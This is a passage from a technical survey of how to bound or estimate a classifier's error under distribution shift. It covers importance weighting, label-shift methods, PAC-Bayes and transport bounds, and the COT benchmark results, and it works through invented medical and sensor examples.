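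Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for every patient who coughs. As in the earlier invented example, 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of other patients. In the source, 10% of patients have pneumonia, so 18% of all patients cough. In the target, 50% cough.

| | Share of source | Weight under covariate shift | Weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia, cough** | 0.09 | 2.78 | 5 |
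| **Pneumonia, no cough (missed)** | 0.01 | 0.61 | 5 |
| **No pneumonia, cough (false alarm)** | 0.09 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| **No pneumonia, no cough** | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The source error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Under covariate shift, each coughing patient has weight 0.50/0.18 = 2.78 and every other patient has weight 0.50/0.82 = 0.61. The target error is then 0.09 · 2.78 + 0.01 · 0.61 = 0.26.

If the evaluator knows the weights and none is larger than M, Hoeffding's inequality gives a certificate with a sampling allowance M times as large as the unweighted one. For 1,000 labelled examples and M = 2.78, the allowance is 0.13 instead of 0.048. Breitholtz and Johansson computed importance-weighted bounds for neural networks.

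Counting coughs is enough to find the weights here, but counting doesn't work for photographs, because almost none occur twice. For such inputs, people usually estimate the weights with a domain classifier. If it is trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs and gives x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, the estimated weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)). A certificate then also needs a bound on the domain classifier's error.

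Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show how much data this can take even when everything else is favourable. In their setting, covariate shift holds and no weight exceeds 2. H contains only two classifiers, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and one of them is perfect on the target. The HΔH-divergence is 0. A single labelled target example would settle which classifier is right. Without one, as Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the source and target samples together contain at least

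√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N]

examples, where N is the number of possible inputs.

The square root can be explained with a simple case in which a random half of the N inputs have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The source draws from all of them, but the target draws from only one of the halves. Only an input that appears in both samples shows which half the target uses. As with shared birthdays, such overlaps become likely only once the sample sizes approach the square root of N. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 10^118 examples. The same case rules out evaluation from small samples, because a model that always predicts 1 is perfect on one possible target and always wrong on the other. Sample size is the only obstacle here, since someone who knew both distributions exactly could compute the error. Ben-David and Urner add that most of a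 sufficiently large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled examples.

Unlabelled data can refute overlap. If 10% of the target X-rays come from a type of scanner that never occurs in the source, the evaluator can use weighting to estimate the error on the rest and count that 10% as errors. A sample can't prove overlap because it may miss rare inputs, but inputs that make up 0.1% of the target add at most 0.001 to the error rate. This limit doesn't apply to models that predict quantities. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) describes a target with a huge value so rare that no test on the sample can detect it, yet a linear model's error on that value can dominate the average.

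Unlabelled data can't confirm that P(y | x) stays the same. They also can't refute it, because the source rule could have produced the labels for any target inputs.

### Label shift

Under label shift, the model flags the same share of each class in source and target. If a share π of target patients has pneumonia, the model flags 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of all target patients. It flags 50% of them, so π must be 0.5. Since the model is wrong about 10% of each class, its target error is 0.10, as on the source.

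The method of Lipton and colleagues extends this to any number of classes. Let C(i, j) be the share of source examples that belong to class j and that the model assigns to class i. This table is the confusion matrix. Let q(i) be the share of target inputs that the model assigns to class i, and ω(j) the frequency of class j in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Then

Σ over j of C(i, j) · ω(j) = q(i) for every class i.

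There are as many equations as unknown weights. With the solution,

target error = sum of C(i, j) · ω(j) over all i ≠ j.

In the example, the weights are 5 and 0.56, and the error is 0.01 · 5 + 0.09 · 0.56 = 0.10.

Every class in the target must also occur in the source. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) states this condition for continuous labels too. The model must also respond differently to different classes, or the equations have no unique solution. A weak model magnifies sampling errors. If the cough model flagged 55% of one class and 45% of the other, an error of 0.01 in the flagged share would change the estimate of π by 0.1. With the actual rates, the change is only 0.0125. Lee and colleagues construct an estimator for averages over the target, such as the error rate, that has the smallest possible variance in large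 samples.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, derive confidence regions that are valid for samples of any size. They place a confidence interval around each C(i, j) and each q(i), and keep every set of non-negative weights that solves the equations for some values inside the intervals. They prove that this is the same as requiring, for every class i,

Σ C_upper(i, j) · ω(j) ≥ q_lower(i) and Σ C_lower(i, j) · ω(j) ≤ q_upper(i).

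Standard linear programming then finds the range of each weight. An earlier method solved the equations by Gaussian elimination with intervals in place of numbers, and its ranges are always at least as wide.

The region also gives a certified upper bound on the error, which is the largest value of the sum of C_upper(i, j) · ω(j) over i ≠ j for any weights ω in the region. For the cough model, with 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.14 with exact binomial intervals and 0.26 with Hoeffding's wider intervals.

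Unlabelled data can refute the assumption of label shift, but not that of covariate shift. Under label shift, the cough model must flag between 10% and 90% of patients, so a target in which it flags 95% refutes the assumption. More generally, an empty region refutes it at the chosen confidence level. Passing this check is only weak evidence for label shift. For target B, the sensor model predicts each class half the time, so both weights are 1 and the estimated error is 0, although the model is always wrong. Checking the raw readings would have exposed the problem, because no mixture of the source classes produces a reading of 0.4.

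Even if the target inputs perfectly match a mixture of the source classes, the shift may not be label shift. The 50% cough rate is consistent with label shift, where the model's error is 0.10, and with covariate shift, where it is 0.26. It is also consistent with a wave of colds that makes healthy people cough while 10% of patients still have pneumonia. In that case neither assumption holds, and the error is 0.42. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Their example has two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose shares of the data change.

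### A limit on how fast labels change

A limit on how fast labels change with the input can help even without overlap, but it usually leaves a range of possible errors. Suppose covariate shift holds and the probability of class 1 changes by at most L per unit of the sensor reading. The source fixes this probability at 0 for a reading of 0 and at 1 for a reading of 1. With L = 2, the probability is at most 0.8 at a reading of 0.4 and at least 0.2 at a reading of 1.4. The model predicts 0 and 1 at these two readings, so its error is at most 0.8. This error bound falls to 0.67 for L = 1.67, the smallest value that permits A, and rises to 1 at L = 2.5, where it is vacuous. It applies directly to the classifier's error, so it does not depend on the slope K of a score, whereas the W1 bound with L = 2 was 1.2 even for the gentle score.

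Labelled source data can rule out values of L that are too small, here any value below 1. Unlabelled target data can't rule out any of the remaining values, because a rule that changes no faster than L allows on the source can always be extended to new inputs within the same limit. Target data can't confirm a value of L either. They only show how far the target is from the source, and therefore how much uncertainty about the error remains under the assumption.

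In high dimensions, the limit doesn't remove the need for enormous samples. Redko and colleagues report a version of the sample-size theorem for rules that satisfy it in a cube with d sides of length 1. The samples must together contain at least

√[(L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ))]

examples. For L = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 53,000 in 20 dimensions and 6 × 10^23 in 100.

The survey also gives a positive result for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest source example. If no weight exceeds M and labels are deterministic, it reaches an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ from

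(4LM√d / (εδ))^(d + 1)

source examples. An evaluator could then compare the model with this classifier, as with g above. But in only two dimensions, with L = 2, M = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula asks for more than 11 billion labelled examples.

### Assuming that the true rule belongs to a known class

An evaluator can also assume that some classifier in a known class H labels both source and target perfectly, so that λ* is 0. With H as the class of threshold classifiers, this assumption gave the sensor model a bound of 0.5, which holds for A and C but not for B.

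*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) turns this idea into a test that accepts or rejects a target. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the algorithm uses the source data to narrow down the possible boundaries. It then rejects the target if too many of its inputs fall where the remaining boundaries disagree. If it accepts, the learned classifier has low target error with high probability. The test must also accept, with high probability, whenever source and target inputs have the same distribution, so it can't reject everything.

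If no member of H is perfect on both source and target, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ*, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no such test can avoid a term of this size. The test can detect target inputs whose labels the source labels don't determine, but it can't detect that λ* is large.

What remains undecided can also be measured without using worst cases. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao start from a probability distribution over possible true classifiers and update it with the source and target samples. They prove that the remaining uncertainty about target labels, measured as entropy, puts a lower limit on the risk of any learner. For the sensor, suppose the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A part with a reading of 0.4 is then cracked with probability 0.4, and the model's expected error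 on the inputs of A and B is 0.2. Target B doesn't affect this average, because no threshold produces its labels.

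## Experiments that computed whole bounds for neural networks

We can calculate every term of a bound by hand for a sensor with two readings, but hardly anyone had tried to do this for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds published between 2007 and 2021 and found that none of the papers had computed its whole bound for a neural network. Some had computed single terms, generally for simpler models, and many used the theory only to design training methods.

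They checked whether each bound needs target labels and whether anyone can compute it for a neural network. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that needs target labels. Sixteen are intractable, many because they take a maximum over classifiers. The three bounds listed under the Wasserstein distance, by Shen, Courty, Dhouib and their colleagues, count as tractable because W1 between two samples can be calculated. But each contains the joint error of the best classifier or a version of it. Calling the bound of Shen and colleagues tractable is also generous, because it requires a proven limit on the network's slope.

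Sampling terms based on the VC dimension or similar measures are also too large to be useful for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore replaced them with PAC-Bayes terms, which they could compute.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over classifiers and limits the average error of a classifier drawn from it at random. The evaluator fixes one distribution, the prior, without looking at the data used for the bound, and chooses another, the posterior, afterwards. The further the posterior has moved from the prior, the more it may have adapted to accidents of the sample, and the larger the penalty. In the version that Breitholtz and Johansson use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

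average true error ≤ (1/a) · average sample error + [KL + ln(1/δ)] / [2a(1 − a)n].

Here n is the number of examples, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, and a is a constant between 0 and 1.

For a neural network, each of the two distributions can be a fixed set of weights plus random noise. If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, KL is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2σ². As an invented example, suppose training moves each of a million weights by 0.01 and σ is 0.05. KL is then 100/0.005 = 20,000. With 50,000 examples, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.80, so the bound is vacuous once the sample error reaches 0.10. More noise would reduce KL but also make the sampled networks less accurate.

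The remedy is to use some of the data to choose the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson train the network for one pass over part of the source data and centre the prior on the resulting weights. They then continue training on all the source data, centre the posterior on the new weights and compute the bound on the examples not used for the prior. If the weights move by 0.001 in this second phase and 35,000 examples remain for the bound, KL is 200 and the penalty falls to 0.012. Using too much of the data for the prior makes the bound worse again, because too few examples remain to compute it.

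With such a prior, most of the learning can happen before the bound is used, and the remaining examples serve much like an ordinary test set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) says that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets. It also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than those from an ordinary test set.

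### Two tasks and four bounds

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In the first, the model must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in a mix of images from MNIST and MNIST-M, a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. For the digit 0, the source gets 1/12 of the MNIST-M images and 11/12 of the MNIST images. The MNIST-M share rises by 1/12 with each digit, and the target gets the remaining images. An MNIST-M image of a zero is therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, which is the largest weight in the task.

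The second task is to predict whether a chest X-ray is labelled "No Finding". The source contains the CheXpert collection and a random fifth of the ChestX-ray14 collection, about 246,000 images in all. The target is the rest of ChestX-ray14, about 90,000 images. The largest weight is again about 11.

The first of the four bounds uses importance weighting. It replaces the sample error in the PAC-Bayes formula with the weighted source error and multiplies the penalty by the largest weight, M. In the invented example, M = 11 raises the penalty from 0.80 to 8.8 with the uninformed prior and from 0.012 to 0.13 with the informed one.

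Two older bounds, by Germain and colleagues, split the error in another way. If we draw two classifiers from the posterior, then in a task with two classes

average error = ½ · disagreement + shared error,

where the shared error is the probability that both are wrong. Disagreement on the target needs no labels, so only the shared error has to carry over from the source. The multiplicative bound multiplies the source's shared error by M. The additive bound instead adds a term for how much the shared error changes, which needs target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson supplied those labels for the sake of comparison.

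The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between source and target inputs. None of the four bounds uses W1, but this one is the most similar to the transport bounds, because MMD and W1 both measure the largest gap between source and target averages over a class of smooth functions.

| Bound | Treatment of the shift | Target labels needed | Result with an informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
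| **Additive** | adds changes in disagreement and shared error | yes | tightest overall |
| **Importance weighting** | weights each source example | no | close behind |
| **Multiplicative** | multiplies all shared error by M | no | generally larger |
| **MMD** | adds a distance between inputs | no | dominated at first by that distance |

### What the bounds came to

All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks without informed priors, and some became non-vacuous with them. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the scale of the digit-task plot goes up to 5 without informed priors and only 1.75 with them. Even a non-vacuous bound can be of little use here, because guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.5.

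The additive bound's lead is misleading. When the posterior has little noise, classifiers drawn from it rarely disagree, so their shared error nearly equals their individual error. The term that needs target labels then nearly equals the change in error between source and target, which is what the evaluator wanted to know.

Importance weighting gave the tightest bound computable without target labels. Covariate shift and overlap hold in both tasks, so the weights fully correct for the shift. An informed prior then keeps KL small at some point in training, which leaves little looseness. The multiplicative bound is looser because it applies the largest weight to every shared error, even on inputs that are rarer in the target than in the source. The MMD bound is looser because the distance between raw images is large and training cannot reduce it.

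The X-ray task was especially favourable to importance weighting, because its bound was in effect computed from labelled target data. The appendix gives a weight of 0 to the CheXpert images, which never occur in the target, and a weight of about 11 to the 22,424 ChestX-ray14 images in the source. The weighted source error is therefore the average error on a random fifth of ChestX-ray14, and the target is the other four fifths.

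Breitholtz and Johansson also knew the weights exactly because they had mixed the data themselves. They warn that a small error in estimated weights may change the bound considerably. Overlap is another demanding condition, and it fails for common benchmarks such as SVHN → MNIST. They cite work showing that overlap vanishes in high dimensions even for Gaussian distributions with slightly different means.

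The guarantee covers the average classifier drawn from the posterior, not the single network deployed. For a finished model and known weights, the earlier Hoeffding certificate is simpler. With 35,000 fresh source examples and M = 11, it adds 0.089 to the weighted source error. PAC-Bayes is useful when the examples in the bound were also used to train the model.

The bounds didn't work well for deciding when to stop training, because the bound wasn't smallest when the target error was lowest. They tended to be lower for network designs that performed well, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider three designs too few to recommend choosing models this way.

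### Later computations

Chen and Xia computed a whole transport bound for a neural network in 2025. Their data came from a competition to predict the transition temperatures of mutated enzymes, and covered about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained a three-layer network on the largest family, using 20 features, and computed its error and their bound for each of the other 179. The test errors mostly lay just below the bound, so the bound was informative and fairly tight. But its concept-shift term requires target labels, so they used the labels of all 179 families, and the bound can't be computed for a new family until a laboratory has measured the transition temperatures.

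*On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) deals with the slope K. It establishes which networks that take sets as inputs are Lipschitz and applies the bound of Shen and colleagues to them, but λ* remains in the bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds have also moved on. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, drop the assumption of known weights and train a network to estimate them. If r(x) is the learned weight and w(x) the true one, the weighted error differs from the target error by

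source average of [w(x) − r(x)] · error at x,

even with unlimited labelled data. If the learned weights are half the true ones wherever the model makes mistakes, for example, the weighted error is half the target error. Their certificate therefore has an extra term for the distance between r and w. They can calculate it for synthetic data, where w is known, but on real data its value is an assumption.

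Enabe and Provasi first tested the method on Gaussian data whose mean shifts by a known amount. Even with exact weights, after a shift of two standard deviations, 10,000 source examples carry only about as much information as 183 unweighted ones. They then used two real tabular data sets with natural shifts and fixed their success criteria in advance. The results met every criterion except the coverage of the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, which failed in line with the amount of label shift in each split. They attribute this failure to the covariate-shift assumption, not to the certificate. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but a user without target labels would have received the same kind of certificate for the splits where it failed.

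Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, remove the restriction to randomly drawn classifiers. They train a simpler surrogate that has a tight error bound and measure how often it disagrees with the model on unlabelled data. The model's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. They report non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks, including ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. But their unlabelled data come from the same distribution as the training data. After a shift, an evaluator could still measure the disagreement on the target data, but the surrogate's bound would no longer apply there.

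Researchers also continue to use these bounds for training. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) restates a PAC-Bayes bound by Germain and colleagues for domain adaptation and describes how training can minimise a PAC-Bayes certificate directly.

### TRACE and the missing Lipschitz constant

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) computes a transport term for image classifiers, but it bounds the change in source error when one model replaces another, not the target error of a fixed model. For example, if a hospital replaces its model with one trained on labelled data from another hospital's scanners, the bound limits how much the average loss on the first hospital's patients changes.

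Apart from sampling terms, their bound is

change in source loss ≤ c · D + (L_old + L_new) · W1.

D is the average distance between the two models' outputs on target inputs, and c limits how fast the loss changes with the output. L_old and L_new limit how fast each model's loss can change with the input while the label stays the same.

One step in the proof repeats the mistake of Gokavarapu and colleagues, who set no limit on how fast the labels change. The inequality above is still true, because it has a more direct proof. At each input, the largest difference between the two models' losses over all possible labels is at most c times the distance between their outputs. The slope of this largest difference is at most L_old + L_new. Duality then gives the bound. This argument needs no labels because it only compares the two models, but for the same reason the bound does not limit the error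 of either one. If the two models are identical, for example, the change is 0 even if both are always wrong.

The true values of L are the steepest slopes anywhere in the input space, which are intractable to compute for a deep network. Anjidani and colleagues instead measure the slope of the loss at held-out examples and take the 0.99 quantile, the value that 99% of the measurements do not exceed. Statistical theory guarantees that this is close to the corresponding quantile for the whole distribution, but not that it is close to the maximum, because the loss may be much steeper at the top 1% of examples or in regions between examples. Their theorem therefore assumes that the measured quantiles are at least as large as the true values of L.

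The sensor example shows how badly this condition can fail. Suppose the old model's score rises from 0 to 1 between readings of 0.45 and 0.55, and the score of a new model trained on target A rises the same way between 1.1 and 1.2. The models agree on both target readings, 0.4 and 1.4, so D is 0. Both scores are flat at every source and target reading, so all the measured slopes are 0. Apart from sampling terms, the computed bound is therefore 0. But cracked source parts read 1, and the new model gives them a score of 0, so the source error rises from 0 to 0.5. With the true slopes of 10, the transport penalty would be 20 · 0.4 = 8, which is valid but vacuous.

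Anjidani and colleagues also replace the W1 distance with a regularised distance that uses squared costs between image features from a separate network. The factor that converts this to distances between inputs is 1 by default. This is practical for comparing shifts, but a certificate would need proof that the result is at least as large as the true W1 penalty.

In experiments with two-dimensional synthetic data, the diagnostic scores followed the actual changes closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for one kind of shift and 0.82 for the other. The bounds were loose. In seven representative runs, they were between 34 and 131 times the actual change. For the largest shift of each kind, the bounds were 32.7 and 21.5, both above the limit of about 20 that clipping the models' outputs places on the loss.

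Results on DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, are harder to interpret. Anjidani and colleagues took a model trained on real images and fine-tuned it on small batches of paintings, chosen to minimise either a transport distance or MMD. They report that the bound was 5 to 9 times the actual change under the transport rule. But they calculated these ratios by dividing a separate ranking score, which has no guarantee, by a change in percentage points. They describe the MMD rule as unstable because it moved the model's outputs further. Yet source error changed less under the MMD rule in all five rounds, while the ranking score was higher in four of them.

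The clearest success was a test of 20 candidate models fine-tuned on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm to source performance, and at the main threshold it ranked every harmful update above every harmless one. A baseline that uses only the model's confidence correctly ranked 98% of the pairs made up of one harmful and one harmless update. The transport distance was nearly the same for all 20 candidates, so the score effectively ranked them by D, the distance between the old and new models' outputs.

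## Benchmarks of transport-based error estimates

Lu and colleagues proposed Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) in 2023. Unlike TRACE, which includes a transport distance between inputs, COT uses only the transport distance from the model's outputs on the target data to the class frequencies of the source data. This distance is an estimate of the target error, not a guaranteed bound.

A typical classifier outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability, which is called its confidence. The simplest label-free estimate, average confidence, subtracts the mean confidence over the target inputs from 1, so a mean of 0.9 gives an estimated error of 0.1. This estimate is right when the model is calibrated on the target, meaning, for example, that predictions with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Developers can calibrate a model on labelled source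 data, but a distribution shift can undo the calibration. They often use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

Suppose the sensor model always gives a probability of 0.9 to the class it predicts. Average confidence then estimates an error of 0.1 for all three targets, but the true errors are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C.

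### How COT works

COT adds one piece of information to the model's probabilities, which is how often each class should occur.

1. Run the model on the target inputs and record the probability vector for each, such as (0.9, 0.1).
2. Take the same number of labels in the proportions of the source, and write them as vectors too: (1, 0) for class 0 and (0, 1) for class 1.
3. Find the coupling of probability vectors and labels with the lowest average cost, where a pair costs the largest difference between matching entries. This average is the estimate.

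If the model gives label y a probability of p(y), pairing the two costs 1 − p(y). The entries for y differ by that amount, and no other entry can differ by more, because the remaining probabilities add up to 1 − p(y). Therefore

COT estimate = min over couplings of the average of 1 − p(y).

COT thus distributes the source's labels among the target inputs to maximise the labels' average probability. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier defined the cost as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probability vector and the label. For the vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the label (1, 0, 0), the cost is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2, which is again 1 − p(y).

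COT's error estimate is never below the estimate from average confidence, which is 1 minus the average confidence. If the labels could occur in any proportions, the transport cost would be lowest when every input was given its predicted class, its most probable label, and the average cost would equal the average-confidence estimate. Fixing the proportions can only raise this cost or leave it unchanged, because it may force some inputs to take less probable labels.

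In target C, both readings produce the vector (0.9, 0.1), but half the source labels are 1. Half the inputs therefore receive label 0 at a transport cost of 0.1 and the other half receive label 1 at a transport cost of 0.9, so COT correctly estimates the error as 0.5. In A and B, the model already predicts each class half the time, so every input keeps its predicted class. COT estimates an error of 0.1 for both, although the error on B is 1.

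The transport cost W in the joint-distribution bound of Courty and colleagues becomes COT if we give distances between inputs no weight and use probabilities in place of predicted classes. Their theorem needs further terms to turn W into an upper bound, and COT leaves these out.

A variant called COTT (COT with thresholding) counts high-cost pairs instead of averaging the costs. Lu and colleagues introduced it because many target inputs have costs near zero even when the model does badly, which lowers the average. The evaluator first runs the transport on labelled source data and chooses a threshold so that the share of pairs at or above it equals the model's known error. The COTT estimate is the share of target pairs at or above that threshold. The idea comes from average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method by Garg and colleagues that sets a confidence threshold on source data in the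 same way and counts the target inputs below it.

On the sensor's source data, the model makes no mistakes and every pair has a transport cost of 0.1. Any COTT threshold above 0.1 therefore fits these data. The table uses a threshold below 0.9.

| | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target A** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Target B** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
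| **Target C** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Limits on error from class frequencies

COT's estimate for C is correct because half the parts are cracked in the class frequencies, while the model classifies every part as sound. Lu and colleagues define the pseudo-label shift as the distance between the class frequencies that a model predicts on the target and the true ones. This distance is the lowest cost of coupling the two sets of frequencies when a pair has cost 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the frequencies.

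Pairing each input's predicted class with its true class is also a coupling, and its cost is the model's error. The cheapest coupling can't cost more than this one, so

pseudo-label shift ≤ target error.

A certificate needs a limit in the other direction, and the cheapest coupling can't provide it. The error can be as large as the cost of the most expensive coupling. With two classes, let a be the share of inputs that the model assigns to class 1, b the share that truly belong to it, and u the share for which both are true. The model is wrong on the other a − u inputs that it assigns to class 1 and on the other b − u inputs that belong there, so

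error = a + b − 2u.

The overlap u can't be larger than a or b, and it can't be smaller than 0 or a + b − 1. Therefore

|a − b| ≤ error ≤ the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

| Predicted share of class 1 | True share | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (targets A and B)** | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| **0% (target C)** | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **5%** | 5% | 0 | 0.10 |
| **5%** | 0.1% | 0.049 | 0.051 |

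When two classes are equally common, any error rate is possible even if the frequencies match, so the range contains the true errors of both A and B. The range is much narrower when one class is rare. The last row shows the pneumonia detector in January, assuming only 0.1% of patients still have the disease.

The upper limit is a certificate if the evaluator can justify the true frequencies used to compute it. In the third row, allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 unlabelled inputs raises the limit from 0.10 to about 0.115 at 99% confidence. The certificate doesn't assume overlap or covariate shift, and it holds however steep the model is. If the evaluator knows only that the true share is at most 8%, the limit before the sampling allowance is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13.

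However, a low error rate is weak evidence that a model detects a rare class well. The error in the third row reaches 0.10 when the model misses every case and all its flags are false alarms. A model that never flagged anyone would have an error of only 0.05.

With more classes, the highest possible error is 1 unless the predicted and true shares of one class add up to more than 1, in which case it is 2 minus their sum. At most one class can meet this condition. The limit is 1, for example, with ten equally common classes that the model predicts equally often.

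Lu and colleagues prove that COT is at least half the pseudo-label shift if the class frequencies are the same in source and target. When the transport plan assigns an input a label other than its predicted class, the model gives that label a probability of at most 0.5, so the transport cost for that input is at least 0.5. The share of inputs assigned such a label is at least the pseudo-label shift. This guarantee doesn't depend on calibration, whereas the error estimate from average confidence can be close to 0 for a model that is always certain and often wrong.

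The guarantee that COT is at least half the pseudo-label shift is still weak, because the shift is itself only a lower limit on the error. Suppose that in target C the model's confidence is 1 for the reading −0.6 and just over 0.5 for the reading 0.4. COT gives label 0 to −0.6 at zero transport cost and label 1 to 0.4 at a transport cost of just over 0.5, so the estimate is just over 0.25. But the class frequencies already show that the error is at least 0.5. An evaluator who accepts COT's assumption can use the pseudo-label shift whenever it is larger than COT, which always brings the estimate closer to the true error.

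COT assumes that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data, so its error estimate can be far too high under label shift. If the share of cracked parts rises from 50% to 90% and the model still makes no mistakes, COT has to assign the label "sound" to 40% of all parts, even though the model correctly classifies them as cracked. If the model's confidence is 0.9 on every part, the estimated error is 0.42.

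### The 2023 benchmark

Lu and colleagues tested COT and COTT on image and text classifiers. They trained each model on source data, calibrated it by temperature scaling and froze it. They then compared the estimates with the true errors on the target data, using the target labels only for this check. The results are mean absolute errors over three training runs, meaning the average distance between estimated and true error in percentage points.

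The shifts were of three kinds. Synthetic shifts applied 19 types of corruption, such as blur, to images at five levels of severity. Novel-subpopulation shifts kept the same classes but changed their members, as when a model is trained on golden retrievers labelled "dog" and tested on huskies. Natural shifts came from differences in data collection, such as different stains on tissue slides.

| Data | Shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
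|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | synthetic | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| **ImageNet** | synthetic | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| **Entity-13** | novel subpopulation | 29.6 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| **Nonliving-26** | novel subpopulation | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| **ImageNet** | natural | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| **Camelyon17 (tissue slides)** | natural | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| **RxRx1 (cell images)** | natural | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
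| **Amazon reviews** | natural | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| **CivilComments (online comments)** | natural | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The ATC column is for a version that measures confidence by the entropy of the probabilities. COT estimated the error more accurately than average confidence did in every comparison. It improved on average confidence most for the synthetic and novel-subpopulation shifts, where confidence was most misleading. On some Nonliving-26 targets, ATC estimated an error of about 0.1 when the true error was close to 1.

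In these two groups, the source and target had the same class frequencies by design, so COT's assumption held. The last four rows come from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications in which the class frequencies change. COTT was not the best method on any of these four data sets. On CivilComments it overestimated the error, and its average miss was three times that of average confidence. Lu and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the change in class frequencies. COT without the threshold remained accurate there, so the changed frequencies alone don't account for the size of COTT's miss.

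Lu and colleagues also resampled the test sets whose class frequencies had matched, to create a mild label shift. COTT still did well on the novel subpopulations, with a miss of 4.6 points on Entity-13 against 12.5 for ATC, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 its miss rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, above ATC's 3.1. Label shift also weakens COT's theoretical guarantee. Its lower limit falls by the full distance between the source and target class frequencies, and disappears once that distance reaches half the pseudo-label shift.

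Sample size matters more for COT than for methods that use only confidence. In the earlier paper, Lu and colleagues found that COT worked best with at least ten target examples per class and 2,000 in total, and deteriorated with only one or two per class. This happens because class frequencies in a small sample differ by chance from the true ones. If we draw 100 images at random from 100 equally common classes, about 37 classes won't appear. COT still has to assign one label from each class to the images, so even a perfect and fully confident model would get an estimated error of about 0.37. The bias is smaller for a model that is often unsure, because assigning the leftover labels to uncertain inputs adds less to the estimated error.

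Lu and colleagues kept the computation manageable by splitting large samples into batches of at most 10,000 and averaging the results. Each batch took about ten seconds.

The benchmark supports using COTT to estimate error when class frequencies stay the same, but it doesn't establish an upper bound. Lu and colleagues say they haven't formulated one, and they rarely saw COT overestimate the error. Mean absolute error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, so it can't replace coverage, which Rosenfeld and Garg measured for COT and for their own upper bound.

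### Comparisons since 2025

COT remains a common baseline. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares its own method with COT and COTT and restates their assumption about class frequencies. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies the same construction to radar.

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) compared COT with a method that learns from a model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. From labelled source data, ALSA learns a set of reference points among these scores, each of which raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction with nearby scores is correct. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over the target inputs. The method doesn't fix the class frequencies, but it assumes that similar scores are about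 as reliable on the target as on the source.

| Data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNetV2 (newly collected images)** | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| **CIFAR-100, corrupted** | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
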